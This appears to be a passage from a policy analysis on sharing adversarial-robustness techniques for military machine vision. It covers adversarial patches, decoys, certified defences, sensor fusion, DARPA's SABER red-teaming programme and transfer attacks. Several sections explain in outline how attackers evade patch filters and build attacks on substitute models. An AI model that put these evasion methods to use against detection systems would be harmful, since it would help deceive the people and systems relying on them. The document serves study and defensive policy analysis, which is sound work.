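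Ordinary retraining also counters some deceptions that were not computed against a model. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, a July 2026 news item from the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, described Russian trucks with zebra stripes. The laboratory's director, Todd Humphreys, explained that such trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so a model may fail to recognise them. The obvious response is to retrain on labelled photographs of striped trucks, which would probably stop the stripes from working. A country at war with the trucks' owner collects those photographs without any foreign advice.

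### Removing the patch, or proving that it cannot matter

Filters that blank out patches before a picture reaches the detector work best on patches like those they were designed for. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained classifiers to tell patched pictures from clean ones, and the best were about 99 per cent accurate on patches used in training. On unfamiliar patches, a network that had ranked second on the familiar ones outperformed them. Kumar and Agarwal also found that patches work better on grainy images. Adding random black and white specks to clean pictures raised the success rate of one set of patches against a common image classifier from 7 to 30 per cent.

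In the street test, the PAD filter located only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had blanked out. Wang and colleagues suspect that the smooth patch looked too normal beside clutter such as building sites. Filters fail more thoroughly when the pattern covers the whole target. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the best filter raised average precision against a patch from 37.3 to 64.4, but no filter got above 5 against patterned clothing. In the experiment with printed suits, the attacker's success rate was 96 per cent with no defence and stayed there with two of the filters, which suggests that they never detected the clothing as a patch. A net or a fully painted hull would pose the same problem.

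A certified defence proves, rather than tests, that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer for a given picture. The program makes many copies of the picture and blanks out a different square in each, spacing the squares so that at least one of them completely covers any patch of the stated size. The attacker's choice of pattern makes no difference in that copy, but the program doesn't know which copy it is.

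*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers every possible patch position six times and, when the masked copies disagree, trusts a label that appears in exactly six of them. For patches that fill 2 per cent of the picture, the paper reports that 75.5 per cent of test pictures were provably safe. The rule as described seems to leave a gap. If a patch fails to fool one of the other copies, the right label appears seven times, and the program goes with the majority, which the patch may control. An older method, PatchCleanser, checks the copies with another round of masking and doesn't depend on this count, so its figure in the same comparison, 62.1 per cent, looks more reliable.

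These guarantees fit military imagery badly:

- The patch must be a single rectangle no larger than the assumed size, and the attacker chooses the size. Wang and colleagues note that ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, breaks when there are several patches or a large one.
- The computing load is heavy. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch 32 pixels wide, CertMask's formula gives 196 masks for a single cover and 1,176 for the sixfold cover, so the model has to run 1,176 times per picture.
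- CertMask names the main object in a picture and does not search a landscape for small ones. From the air, a mask big enough to hide a roof patch also hides most of the truck.

ObjectSeeker does protect object detection, specifically against patches that hide objects. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it raised the share of provably safe detections by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier methods. A related approach, certified detection, guarantees an alarm when a patch is present, whereas CertMask guarantees the right answer. It resembles abstention, since the alarm lets an operator take a second look. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that existing versions give no guarantee for pictures that the model gets wrong even without a patch, and they propose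 a method that covers some of these.

### What hardening costs on ordinary pictures

Older studies found large losses of performance on clean pictures. Wang and colleagues cite one in which adversarial training cut a detector's clean precision by 36 per cent, and others in which image classifiers lost up to 20 per cent of their accuracy. Recent losses are usually much smaller. The full method of Li and colleagues lowered average precision from 96.2 to 95.4 on ordinary photographs of people, and raised it from 86.4 to 92.5 on a set of rendered scenes. CertMask's best model classified 84.5 per cent of clean pictures correctly, against 84.8 per cent without the defence. ObjectSeeker lost about 1 per cent. Some defences still lose much more. One that surrounds each picture with a computed frame scored 69.1 in the tests by Li and colleagues.

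The small averages hide losses in conditions that matter to an army, such as ARMOR's drop on blurred images of moving model cars. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that their adversarially trained detector did worse as people moved away from the camera. They attributed this to a known weakness of such detectors with small objects, and vehicles also look small from a drone.

Whether hardening pays depends on how many targets carry patches. Suppose it adds $g$ to the confidence in a patched vehicle and takes $c$ from the confidence in a clean one, and let $q$ be the share of vehicles with patches. The average improves if

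$$q \cdot g > (1-q)\cdot c, \quad \text{that is, if } q > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

In the street test with printed patches, ARMOR gained 0.37 in confidence over ordinary retraining on patched cars and lost 0.04 on clean ones, so it is worth using once about one vehicle in ten carries a patch. In the test with moving model cars, it gained 0.36 and lost 0.30, which raises the required share to about 45 per cent. This calculation treats every point of confidence as equally valuable, which is wrong near the cut-off, but it shows why a rival that meets few patches might leave a free method unused. The deceiver has some control over the share of patched vehicles, $q$, and could use patches so rarely that hardening never seems worthwhile.

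### Why a good decoy survives

Adversarial training keeps the label $y$ fixed. The program shows the model a truck with a pattern on it and trains it to keep answering "truck". When a drone films an inflatable truck, the image is unaltered and accurately shows a decoy. The detector answers "truck" because the decoy has the features it uses to recognise trucks, and adversarial training makes it rely on those features more strongly.

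Probability theory shows the limit of what any training could do here. Let $x$ be the sensor data from an object that is either real or a decoy:

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid x)}{P(\text{decoy}\mid x)} \;=\; \frac{p(x\mid \text{real})}{p(x\mid \text{decoy})}\;\times\;\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{decoy})}$$

The last fraction is the odds that an object is a real gun before anyone looks. The middle fraction is how much likelier the sensor data are to come from a real gun than from a decoy. Training can teach a model to use that ratio, but it can't produce a difference that the sensor didn't record. If a decoy looks the same as a gun through a given camera, the ratio is 1 and the picture adds nothing. With 10 real guns and 40 such decoys in a field, every gun-shaped object has a 20 per cent chance of being real, however good the detector.

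ARMOR might make a detector worse at spotting decoys. Blacking out the background during training teaches the model to ignore what surrounds a vehicle. The surroundings often reveal a decoy, for example when no tracks lead to what looks like a gun weighing several tonnes. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and a rival could use a separate program to look for such clues.

A defender can also train a model on labelled pictures of decoys, with "decoy" as one of its possible answers. This helps as long as the decoys have a giveaway, such as a visible seam or a missing shadow under the barrel. A Euromaidan Press article about a *Forbes* report on Ukrainian dummy tanks quotes an analyst, Mittal, who warns that decoys have to keep evolving to stay ahead of imaging that can tell them from real equipment. Training on decoys also lets the deceiver add a decoy's giveaway to real guns so that the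 rival's software dismisses them.

Decoy builders are still guessing how their decoys affect software. In November 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* described fake firing positions with uniformed mannequins along supply roads. The mannequins are probably there to distract drones with machine vision, but the agency adds that no reliable data on their effect exist. In War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, a former soldier who now runs a decoy company argues that deception should target the whole automated chain from sensor to decision. He had seen a fake radio call move Russian soldiers at Pokrovsk, but he says he has not observed the effect he proposes on automated classifiers.

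### What a second sensor adds

If the rival also has radar, its data add another ratio to the calculation. Suppose the radar data are 20 times likelier to come from a real gun than from an inflatable one, and the radar's errors are unrelated to the camera's. The odds that the object is real then rise from 1 to 4 to 5 to 1, or from 20 to 83 per cent. ICEYE, a company that sells images from radar satellites, explains in *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* that radar echoes depend on an object's material, shape and inner structure, so a decoy shaped like a tank can show up as something else. ICEYE has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the physics is not in dispute.

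Decoy makers respond by copying more signatures. In the Danish exercise, the armed forces tested metal decoys built to return the same radar echo as the real object. According to TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (2026), the Chinese manufacturer Gauss advertises inflatable vehicles that imitate heat and radar signals, and some aircraft replicas reportedly cost only several hundred dollars. Nobody has independently shown how well the imitation works, according to Blick's *Russland kauft aufblasbare Kriegswaffen in China*. If it works poorly, a rival with a second sensor can already tell the cheap models from real equipment.

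Two sensors don't give automatic protection, because the designer has to decide what happens when they disagree, and the best rule against hiding is the worst one against decoys. Suppose, with invented numbers and independent errors, that a patched truck escapes the camera 90 per cent of the time and the radar 20 per cent, while a decoy fools the camera 80 per cent of the time and the radar 20 per cent. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the truck escapes 18 per cent of the time and the decoy succeeds 84 per cent. If both sensors must detect a target, the truck escapes 92 per cent of the time and the decoy succeeds 16 per cent.

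| Rule | Patched trucks missed | Decoys reported as real |
|---|---|---|
| Report if either sensor finds a target | 18% | 84% |
| Report only if both sensors find a target | 92% | 16% |

A force that expects both kinds of deception could send every disagreement to a person. That takes time and staff, and an opponent can overload the staff by causing many disagreements.

Systems in practice don't rely on all their sensors equally either. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models for self-driving cars that combine camera and radar data. They disturbed one sensor at a time in recorded traffic data. Moderate blurring of the camera image cut the average precision of the two object detectors among them by about a quarter. Adding false radar points, half as many as there were real ones, cut it by 2 per cent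 in one detector and 7 per cent in the other. These models search mainly in the camera image and keep only the radar points that match something found there, so they mostly discard false radar echoes that have no visible object behind them. For the same reason, the radar helped little when the camera failed.

A rival with such a system would therefore largely ignore spoofed radar echoes but could still be fooled through its camera. However, the experiment used blur and random false points, not patches or decoys, and military systems may weigh their sensors differently. Zhou, Wu and colleagues recommend that designers estimate how reliable each sensor is at a given moment and check the sensors against each other. The 2022 RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues likewise recommended combining sensors, as well as images taken at different rates and resolutions, as a further defence against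 attempts to hide.

### Which options a rival's better training would blunt

| Deception | Hardening that answers it | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch on a vehicle | Retraining on local pictures, then random patches or adversarial training | Patches computed against the hardened detector; some effect in blur and bad weather |
| Pattern over a whole surface | Adversarial training with faint changes to the whole picture | Patterns computed against the hardened detector |
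| Unfamiliar paint, such as stripes | Retraining on pictures of it | The next new paint, until the rival has pictures |
| Corner reflectors on a vehicle | Retraining on radar images that contain them | The bright spots, which attract attention to the vehicle |
| Decoy that imitates looks only | A second sensor; training on decoys | Its effect on drones that carry only a camera |
| Decoy that imitates several signatures | Better sensors, or clues from the surroundings | Most of its effect |
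| Spoofed radar echoes | Discarding echoes that a camera does not confirm | Spoofing at ranges or in weather where no camera can see |
| Poisoned data | Control over where training data come from | All of it, if the rival only trains against patches |
| Saturation | More processing capacity and more reviewers | Nearly all of it |

Training changes only a model's weights, so it works best against patches, patterned surfaces and odd paint, which exploit those weights. The rival gets part of the protection against paint, and to a lesser degree against patches, by retraining on its own pictures. For these two, sharing a good hardening method therefore hurts the sharer only to the extent that the method outperforms ordinary retraining, and only if the rival accepts lower accuracy on clean images.

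Decoys have the best record in the field, and better training threatens them less than any other kind of deception. Countering them mostly takes extra equipment, such as a radar or heat sensor on a drone that now carries only a camera, and a scientific exchange on robustness doesn't supply that equipment. But if a rival already flies both a camera and a radar and uses the radar only to confirm what the camera finds, sharing a good procedure for weighing the two sensors against each other could harm the sharer more than sharing any method for resisting adversarial patches.

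## What sharing test techniques gives the rival

Most robustness tests contain a working attack, because the usual way to find out how easily an opponent could fool a detector is to try to fool it. So a state that shares its testing methods but not its training methods may be conceding more than it seems, even though testing a detector doesn't make it harder to fool.

### Why a good test needs a strong attack

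Suppose a tester has 1,000 photographs of trucks and wants to know in how many a detector would still find the truck if an opponent could print any pattern on its roof. For each photograph, the tester searches for the pattern that most increases the detector's loss. An attacker runs the same search, which is also the inner step of adversarial training. If the search hides the truck in 300 photographs, the tester reports a robustness of 70 per cent.

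That figure is an upper limit. No search tries every permitted pattern, so a pattern that this one missed might hide some of the other 700 trucks. If a better search hides 600 trucks, robustness was never above 40 per cent and the first test overstated it. A tester who wants a more accurate figure therefore needs a stronger attack.

Some tests don't involve an attack. Engineers can add fog, snow or blur to pictures and count the errors without searching for the worst case. The certified defences rest on a proof, so checking one doesn't require an attack either. A state could share both kinds of test without giving its rival an attack method, but fog tests show little about how a system handles deliberate deception, and a certificate covers only patches up to a stated size.

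### SABER

The US military is building a test in which experts play the enemy and attack robot vehicles and drones to find their weaknesses. DARPA announced this AI red team in a call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). Other research teams lend the vehicles. In the first exercise, the red team will try to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a goal. In the second, it will try to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions.

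SABER will only look for weaknesses, though DARPA presents it as protection. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, said that soldiers deserve to know that their AI is secure. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told bidders that it was interested in vulnerability assessment and "not interested in defense". The red team will give the vehicles' developers feedback, but making the vehicles more robust is out of scope.

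One bidder asked whether SABER would accept means of attacking "adversarial" AI-enabled drones, and DARPA replied that this was "certainly within scope". The answer is one line long, and DARPA has announced no exercise against a foreign drone, so it is only weak evidence of a plan to use the results offensively. The list of intended recipients adds slightly to that evidence, because it includes both the Pentagon's office for operational testing and US Cyber Command, which carries out cyberattacks as well as defending networks.

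DARPA has awarded at least three contracts, worth about $12.6 million in total. BAE Systems received $3.9 million on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million that month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company in New York State, announced a two-year, $4 million contract.

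DARPA had planned to start in November 2025. If the 24-month schedule began with the February awards instead, the first exercise opened around June 2026 with a week of baseline runs using existing tools, and the programme will end in early 2028. No results appear to be public, and few details are likely to follow, because participants in the exercises need at least a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication in advance.

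### What each step of a test produces

A test starts with a threat model, which helps an owner decide what to defend but does little by itself against anyone else's system. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that anyone trying to defeat or protect an AI system has to consider its sensors, data links and surroundings as well as the model. Bastian's (2025) slide presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, which has the same title as the call for bids, marks eight points where an opponent could interfere with a drone's AI. DARPA approved the slides for unlimited public release, so it presumably saw little harm in listing the points.

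The tester then chooses how much access the attacker gets. DARPA plans to try four levels, white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box, but doesn't define them in its answers. In common usage, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, a gray-box attacker has only part of it, such as the model's design, and a black-box attacker can only feed the model inputs and see its outputs. Hidden-box probably means that the attacker can't do even that, since the bidder who asked about it wrote "no box".

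Comparing results across the four levels shows the owner which secrets are worth guarding but is of no direct use against another country's system. Hidden-box attack methods are useful against a rival, because an army seldom has better access than that to its drones. DARPA asked bidders for experience with low-access methods in particular. It also ruled out giving the red team weights or passwords beforehand, although the team may steal the weights through a cyberattack. DARPA hasn't explained how this rule fits with white-box tests. Perhaps the red team will get more access in later experiments, or will have to break in.

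Testers end up with inputs that make the system fail and the software that found them. If a pattern hides a truck from a detector, the owner can retrain the detector on that pattern, but the pattern may not transfer to another country's detector. The software is more versatile because its user can run it on any available model, including a substitute for someone else's. DARPA told bidders it wanted attacks that could be "generic", meaning usable against a variety of systems. Bastian expects methods that work on both the ground vehicle and the drone to carry over to new systems, because the two differ in viewpoint, sensors and movement. Two vehicles are a small sample, but if the claim holds, the methods would also carry over to the vehicles of the state that shares them.

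The field trial comes next. DARPA argues that laboratory results show only the most an attack could achieve, because experimenters usually control every input and have the model's weights. The ground vehicle will probably carry cameras, heat sensors, radar, satellite navigation and lidar (which measures distances with a laser), so the red team has to consider several sensors at once. The owner learns how its vehicle behaves under attack, while the red team learns how to make an effect that survives distance and bad weather, and most of that knowledge applies to other vehicles. It is valuable because strong results on a computer can fade outdoors, as they did in the Jeep experiment by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues.

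Finally, the tester gives the attack a score. SABER's formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

Here $P$ is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The weights $\theta$ add to 1 and express how much each item matters. A higher score means a more effective red team, and DARPA wants each exercise to end with a score 40 per cent above the baseline.

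Suppose the three weights are equal, and the first attack leaves the vehicle at 90 per cent of its normal speed while using 60 per cent of the maximum time and cost. The score is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and the target is 2.0. The team could reach the target either by slowing the vehicle to 30 per cent of normal speed for the same time and cost, or by halving the time and cost while the vehicle still travels at 90 per cent. Only $P$ describes the vehicle. An owner has some interest in $T$ and $C$, because opponents are more likely to use quick, cheap attacks, but progress on them mostly benefits the attacker.

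### Chinese tools sold as defence

Chinese companies sell AI testing as a product. According to Defense One, RealSafe, from the AI safety company RealAI, automatically builds test cases that try to fool a model and checks how well the model withstands them. Qi'anxin sells tools that simulate attacks and monitor a model's inputs and outputs for tampering, and Tencent Cloud runs a red-team programme for large models. Tye Graham and Peter Singer write in the Defense One article that the companies market these tools as defence, but that the tools also sharpen skills for use against an opponent's algorithms.

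They give no example of the PLA using any of the products, and their remark fits some products better than others. A filter that blocks malicious prompts or leaks doesn't generate attacks. Testing a chatbot is also quite different from testing a drone's target detector. DARPA excludes language models from SABER, though it told a bidder that some skills learned from attacking such models would probably transfer.

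The remark fits RealSafe best, because RealSafe generates attacks. A research platform with the same name appears in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, a slide presentation from Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose researchers ran 15 attacks against 16 defences on standard collections of photographs. If the commercial product grew out of that platform, its early tests were very different from recognising trucks in drone footage. RealAI's chief executive, Tian Tian, says the company has served more than 100 clients in government, finance and other fields, according to TMTPost's *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool*, though the government clients may not include the armed forces.

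American companies describe such work in much the same way. Kitware began its announcement by promising techniques to protect against attacks, then said it leads the development of physical attack techniques for SABER. We can therefore tell little about what a rival could do with a test tool from whether a company calls it defensive.

### What the rival can do with the techniques

Shared test techniques would help a rival find and close the gaps in its own systems. Testing only finds the gaps, but it also produces the failing inputs that adversarial training uses, so a rival with the search software already has the part of that method that generates attacks. It can also respond by adding a sensor or keeping a weak system out of service. As with training, the benefit is mainly against the attacks that the test includes.

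If the sharer includes attacks that it plans to use in war, the rival can prepare for them, and the sharer loses those deceptions first. The sharer therefore has a reason to leave out its best attacks. The rival might then greatly overestimate its system's robustness and trust a system that the sharer can still fool. That misplaced trust would be dangerous if the rival's weapons can start or widen a war. A cautious rival would probably suspect the omission and discount its test results.

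The techniques would also give the rival more ways to attack the state that shared them. Unlike the loss of a deception, this would harm even a state that never planned to deceive anyone's AI. The extent of the harm depends on what the rival lacks. Bastian told bidders in 2025 that operational AI red-teaming did not exist and that the US military had no adequate tools for it. He was making the case for his own programme, but if he was right, a rival that received SABER's finished toolkit could skip years of work.

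The table rates what a sharer might hand over. The ratings are judgements based on the steps above, since nobody has measured these effects.

| What the sharer hands over | Help in hardening the rival's systems | Help in attacking the sharer's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Threat list, access levels, scoring rule | Some, as a guide to what to test | Very little |
| Tests with fog, blur or snow | Some, mostly against bad conditions | Very little |
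| Search software | Large, if the rival retrains on what it finds | Depends on how good a substitute model the rival can build |
| Ready-made hidden-box attacks | Large, against those attacks | Large, perhaps without any substitute |
| Ways of making attacks work outdoors | Moderate, for realistic trials | Large |
| Results from the sharer's own vehicles | Small | Large, because they point to the weak spots |

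The first two rows are general test procedure. The search software and everything needed to use an attack in the field belong to an operational toolkit. DARPA has drawn a similar line with SABER, publishing its scoring formula, timetable and list of weak points but running the exercises under Secret rules. The line is not exact, because DARPA expects that teams can do much of the research between exercises in unclassified settings, and it released test software openly under GARD, an earlier programme on defences. It also keeps techniques classified above Secret out of SABER, so the United States may have stronger attacks that no SABER toolkit would contain.

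A test procedure turns into a toolkit as people add detail and automate it. Testing a detector against printed patterns from several heights is general advice that any engineer could give, but software that produces the patterns, adjusts them for the printer and the weather, and works without access to the target is close to a weapon. Bastian wants SABER to lead eventually to an automated agent that takes information about an AI-enabled system and recommends the most effective ways to attack it. A rival could use such an agent to test its own drone and then to find ways to attack the sharer's.

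## How knowing a defence helps the side that attacks it

A state that shares a hardening method with a rival also learns how the rival has probably hardened its systems. Attacks designed around a known defence usually do much better than attacks designed without that knowledge, so the state may regain some of the ability to deceive that it loses when the rival trains its systems better. How much it regains depends on whether an attacker's advantage comes from knowing the method or from having the trained model itself.

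### Attacks built for one defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete and limited only by the threat model.

The LGS filter finds areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they do in most computed patches, and smooths them before the picture reaches the detector. This wipes out a busy patch, unless the attacker knows about LGS and adds a penalty for sharp differences to the optimisation, which produces a smooth patch that the filter does not alter.

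Other defences interfere with the calculation an attacker uses to improve a patch. The attacker needs the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. Some filters contain steps, such as rounding, that make the gradient useless. An attacker who knows about such a filter can run the picture through it as normal, then calculate the gradient as though the filter did nothing. This gradient is only approximate, but it is often good enough to improve the patch.

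### Re-tests of published defences

Researchers have repeatedly used such attacks to overturn earlier results. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and that a later team got past seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, one for each distinct idea, and beat them all. In most cases, they reduced the defended model's accuracy to that of a baseline model. They reported every defence they had originally chosen, so the result doesn't come from leaving out failures, but the sample wasn't random.

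Nearly all the developers of these defences had already tried adaptive attacks, often by reusing one that had beaten an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the developers' own. They read each paper and its source code, worked out which component the defence depended on, and attacked that component. They concluded that nobody can automate this work, because each defence needs its own attack. That would count against the automated agent Bastian wants SABER to produce, though the conclusion dates from 2020 and software that writes code may have weakened it. If it still holds, the side that shares a defence normally has the advantage in attacking it, because it normally understands the defence better than the side that receives it.

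The newest re-test of patch defences is less one-sided. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences on 11 person detectors, using 94 kinds of patch. Average precision under attack was 30.7 out of 100 without a defence and about 76 with the two best filters, NutNet and PAD. Attacks adapted to each filter got past SAC and LGS easily but hardly affected PAD.

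Two weaker filters, Zmask and Jedi, also held up. Zmask looks for unusually strong responses inside the detector, and Jedi looks for very dense detail. A patch needs these properties to work, so an attacker who removes them to escape the filter also weakens the patch. LGS failed because it looks for roughness, which a patch doesn't need. A sharer gains most from knowing a defence like LGS, which it can evade without weakening its patches.

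PAD's result is less reassuring. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to a large, complex model inside the filter, which makes gradients hard to optimise. The seven defences from 2018 also relied on making gradients hard to use, and they failed once attackers found a way around this. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per picture, which is far too slow for a drone in flight.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports the same mistake with defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training pictures. These defences had looked strong partly because their developers tested them only with fixed attacks.

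Adversarial training has survived adaptive testing better than most defences, but it still helps an attacker to know how the defender did it. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) took five programs that spot faked images and trained each to resist one way of computing perturbations. Against programs trained on a many-step search, that search succeeded on at most 0.3 per cent of images, while a cruder one-step search succeeded on 7 to 43 per cent, depending on the program. Against programs trained on the one-step search, the many-step search succeeded on 8 to 72 per cent. So an attacker who knows which search the defender trained on can use a different one.

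Most of these re-tests gave the attacker the finished model's weights as well as its design, as did the ARMOR tests with an informed attacker. The results therefore show the most that a sharer could gain. A sharer that knows only the recipe has to train a substitute model and hope that the attack transfers to the rival's model.

### Why models trained the same way err alike

An attack can transfer even when the substitute is a poor copy of the target. In the simplified detector described earlier, changing all 1.2 million numbers by 0.01 in the harmful direction moved the score by 12. If the attacker can't see the weights and uses a substitute whose weights have the right sign for only 60 per cent of the numbers, 720,000 changes move the score the way the attacker wants and 480,000 move it back. The score still moves by 2.4, enough to cross any cut-off between 0 and 1. If the two models were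 unrelated, the signs would agree about half the time and the effects would mostly cancel out.

Models become alike when they learn the same task from similar pictures, and hardening seems to make them more alike. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that an ordinary classifier shown a picture of an ostrich relied on feather texture and patches of background, while a hardened version relied on the head, body and legs. A model can pick up on many different textures, but an ostrich has only a few large parts, so hardened models tend to rely on the same ones. An attack that disrupts how one model recognises those parts then does the same to others.

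One picture is weak evidence, but other work supports the same conclusion. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that after adversarial training, even networks of different designs ignored the same changes to a picture. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 designs by how well attacks carried over between them. Switching designs changed a model's weaknesses more than restarting the training from new random numbers or adjusting the training settings did. A rival that uses the sharer's training method on the same design would therefore probably get a model with many of the same weaknesses, even though every weight is different.

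Researchers still disagree about why attacks transfer. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) list ten theories in *RobustBlack* and point out that most of the supporting experiments used weak or undefended targets.

### Substitutes that are themselves hardened

If hardened models share weaknesses, an attacker facing one should build the attack on another. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this idea with attacks meant to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. Against Xception, an ordinary image classifier, attacks built on an unhardened substitute model succeeded 46 per cent of the time, and attacks built on a slightly hardened one succeeded 77 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 56 per cent when the substitute was trained to resist changes ten times larger. Against hardened targets, attacks built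 on ordinary substitutes failed, and success rose substantially as the substitute became more robust.

Later studies are much larger. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, some of them hardened. Awad and colleagues hardened 36 designs with one recipe and tested transfer on some of them. The table gives the percentage of pictures the targets mislabelled. The figures for Fenaux and colleagues come from one of their stronger attacks. "Change" is the most the attacker could alter any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

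| Test | Ordinary substitute, ordinary target | Hardened substitute, ordinary target | Ordinary substitute, hardened target | Hardened substitute, hardened target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenaux and colleagues, tiny pictures, change of 8 | 85.6 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 29.5 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, larger pictures, change of 4 | 58.2 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| Awad and colleagues, larger pictures, change of 16 | 67.1 | 73.4 | 51.9 | 86.8 |

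Even without an attack, the hardened models that Fenaux and colleagues tested mislabelled 12 per cent of the tiny pictures and 28 per cent of the larger ones. On the larger pictures, an ordinary substitute therefore caused almost no extra errors, and a hardened one added about 8 percentage points. The gain was far bigger in Awad and colleagues' test, but they let the attacker change pixels by up to 16 and had trained the targets to resist changes of only 2. Neither limit describes a printed patch, which changes a small area strongly.

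The studies disagree about whether a hardened substitute helps against ordinary targets. Fenaux and colleagues found it a poor choice, as did Djilani and colleagues, who measured an average loss of 35 percentage points. Awad and colleagues found a small gain, possibly because they had hardened their substitutes only lightly. Springer and colleagues also got their best results on ordinary targets with slight hardening.

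In Djilani and colleagues' tests, a hardened substitute helped an attacker much less than access to the target's weights. The target, Swin-L, is among the most robust classifiers on a public ranking. One transfer attack changed its answer on 0.5 per cent of pictures with an ordinary substitute and on 8.2 per cent with a hardened one. A standard attack with access to Swin-L's weights succeeded on 26 per cent, so the hardened substitute closed a little under a third of the gap. That substitute came from a different research paper than Swin-L, so an attacker who had never been told Swin-L's recipe could have done as well.

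Fenaux and colleagues' hardened models also came from many different papers, and how robust the substitute was hardly mattered. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using a hardened model made by any method. None of these experiments measures how much more an attacker gains by using the target's own hardening method, which is what matters most to a side deciding whether to share.

The evidence is thinner for object detectors. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a patch on two detectors and tested it on a third, SSD. SSD's mean average precision was 32.1 with this patch, 37.5 with an older patch computed on a single detector, and 56.9 with a plain grey square. The older patch transferred fairly well, and using a second detector improved the attack modestly. The study did not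 include a hardened detector, so the best guide to those is still the experiment with printed suits. A suit computed on somebody else's hardened detector would probably do better than one computed on an unhardened detector and worse than one computed on the target itself.

### What the recipe leaves out

A sharer that knows the defence method still lacks the rival's weights, training pictures and sensors. In the terms DARPA uses for SABER, it has gray-box access at best. Even small unknowns can matter. Djilani and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks were seven times less effective when the attacker didn't know how the target processed pictures before analysing them. Attackers who accounted for this step easily recovered the loss. An army could learn such details from a captured drone but probably not from a scientific exchange.

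Sometimes these unknowns protect the target very little. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) attacked programs that spot AI-generated images, and the programs stayed highly vulnerable even as the attacker's knowledge of the training data and the detection method was taken away step by step. In such a case the sharer doesn't need the recipe, so sharing it brings no advantage in return.

The rival can also change the recipe without telling anyone. It could train a different design, add its own pictures or put a filter in front of the detector. The comparison of 69 designs suggests that a new design would make more difference than new training settings. The sharer might therefore prepare patches against a system that the rival doesn't use and, by relying on them, do worse than if it had assumed nothing about the rival's system.

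Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate what an attacker gains from knowing only whether the target is hardened. In their model, a defender chooses between an ordinary and a hardened classifier, and an attacker chooses between an ordinary and a hardened substitute. The payoffs are the error rates in the table. On the larger pictures, a defender that announces its choice does best to harden. The attacker responds with a hardened substitute, and the error rate is 36.4 per cent. A defender that keeps its choice secret can lower the error rate to 36.1 per cent by leaving its classifier unhardened about 22 per cent of the time, because the attacker can then no longer count on facing a hardened model.

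Knowing whether the defender has hardened its model therefore gains the attacker about a third of a percentage point. Across nine attacks and two sets of pictures, the gain never exceeded about one point, and it was zero in seven of the 18 combinations. It is small because the best defender hardens most of the time anyway, so the attacker can guess. A sharer that learns only that its rival is now hardened gains little. It needs details that it couldn't have guessed, such as which attacks the hardening method covers or how well it copes with small objects.

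The small figure comes from a model with only two choices. A rival could install hardened detectors of different designs on different drones. A patch on a truck roof would then have to work against all of them, because the crew can't tell which drone will fly over. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that mixing defences in this way would protect much better than their simple case, but they didn't test it.

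### The sharer's own systems

If the sharer hardens its own drones with the recipe it shared, a rival can train a model on the same recipe and use it as a substitute for the drones' model when designing adversarial patches for its own trucks. Awad and colleagues describe this as a risk to the whole population of models, because each hardened model can be used to attack the others.

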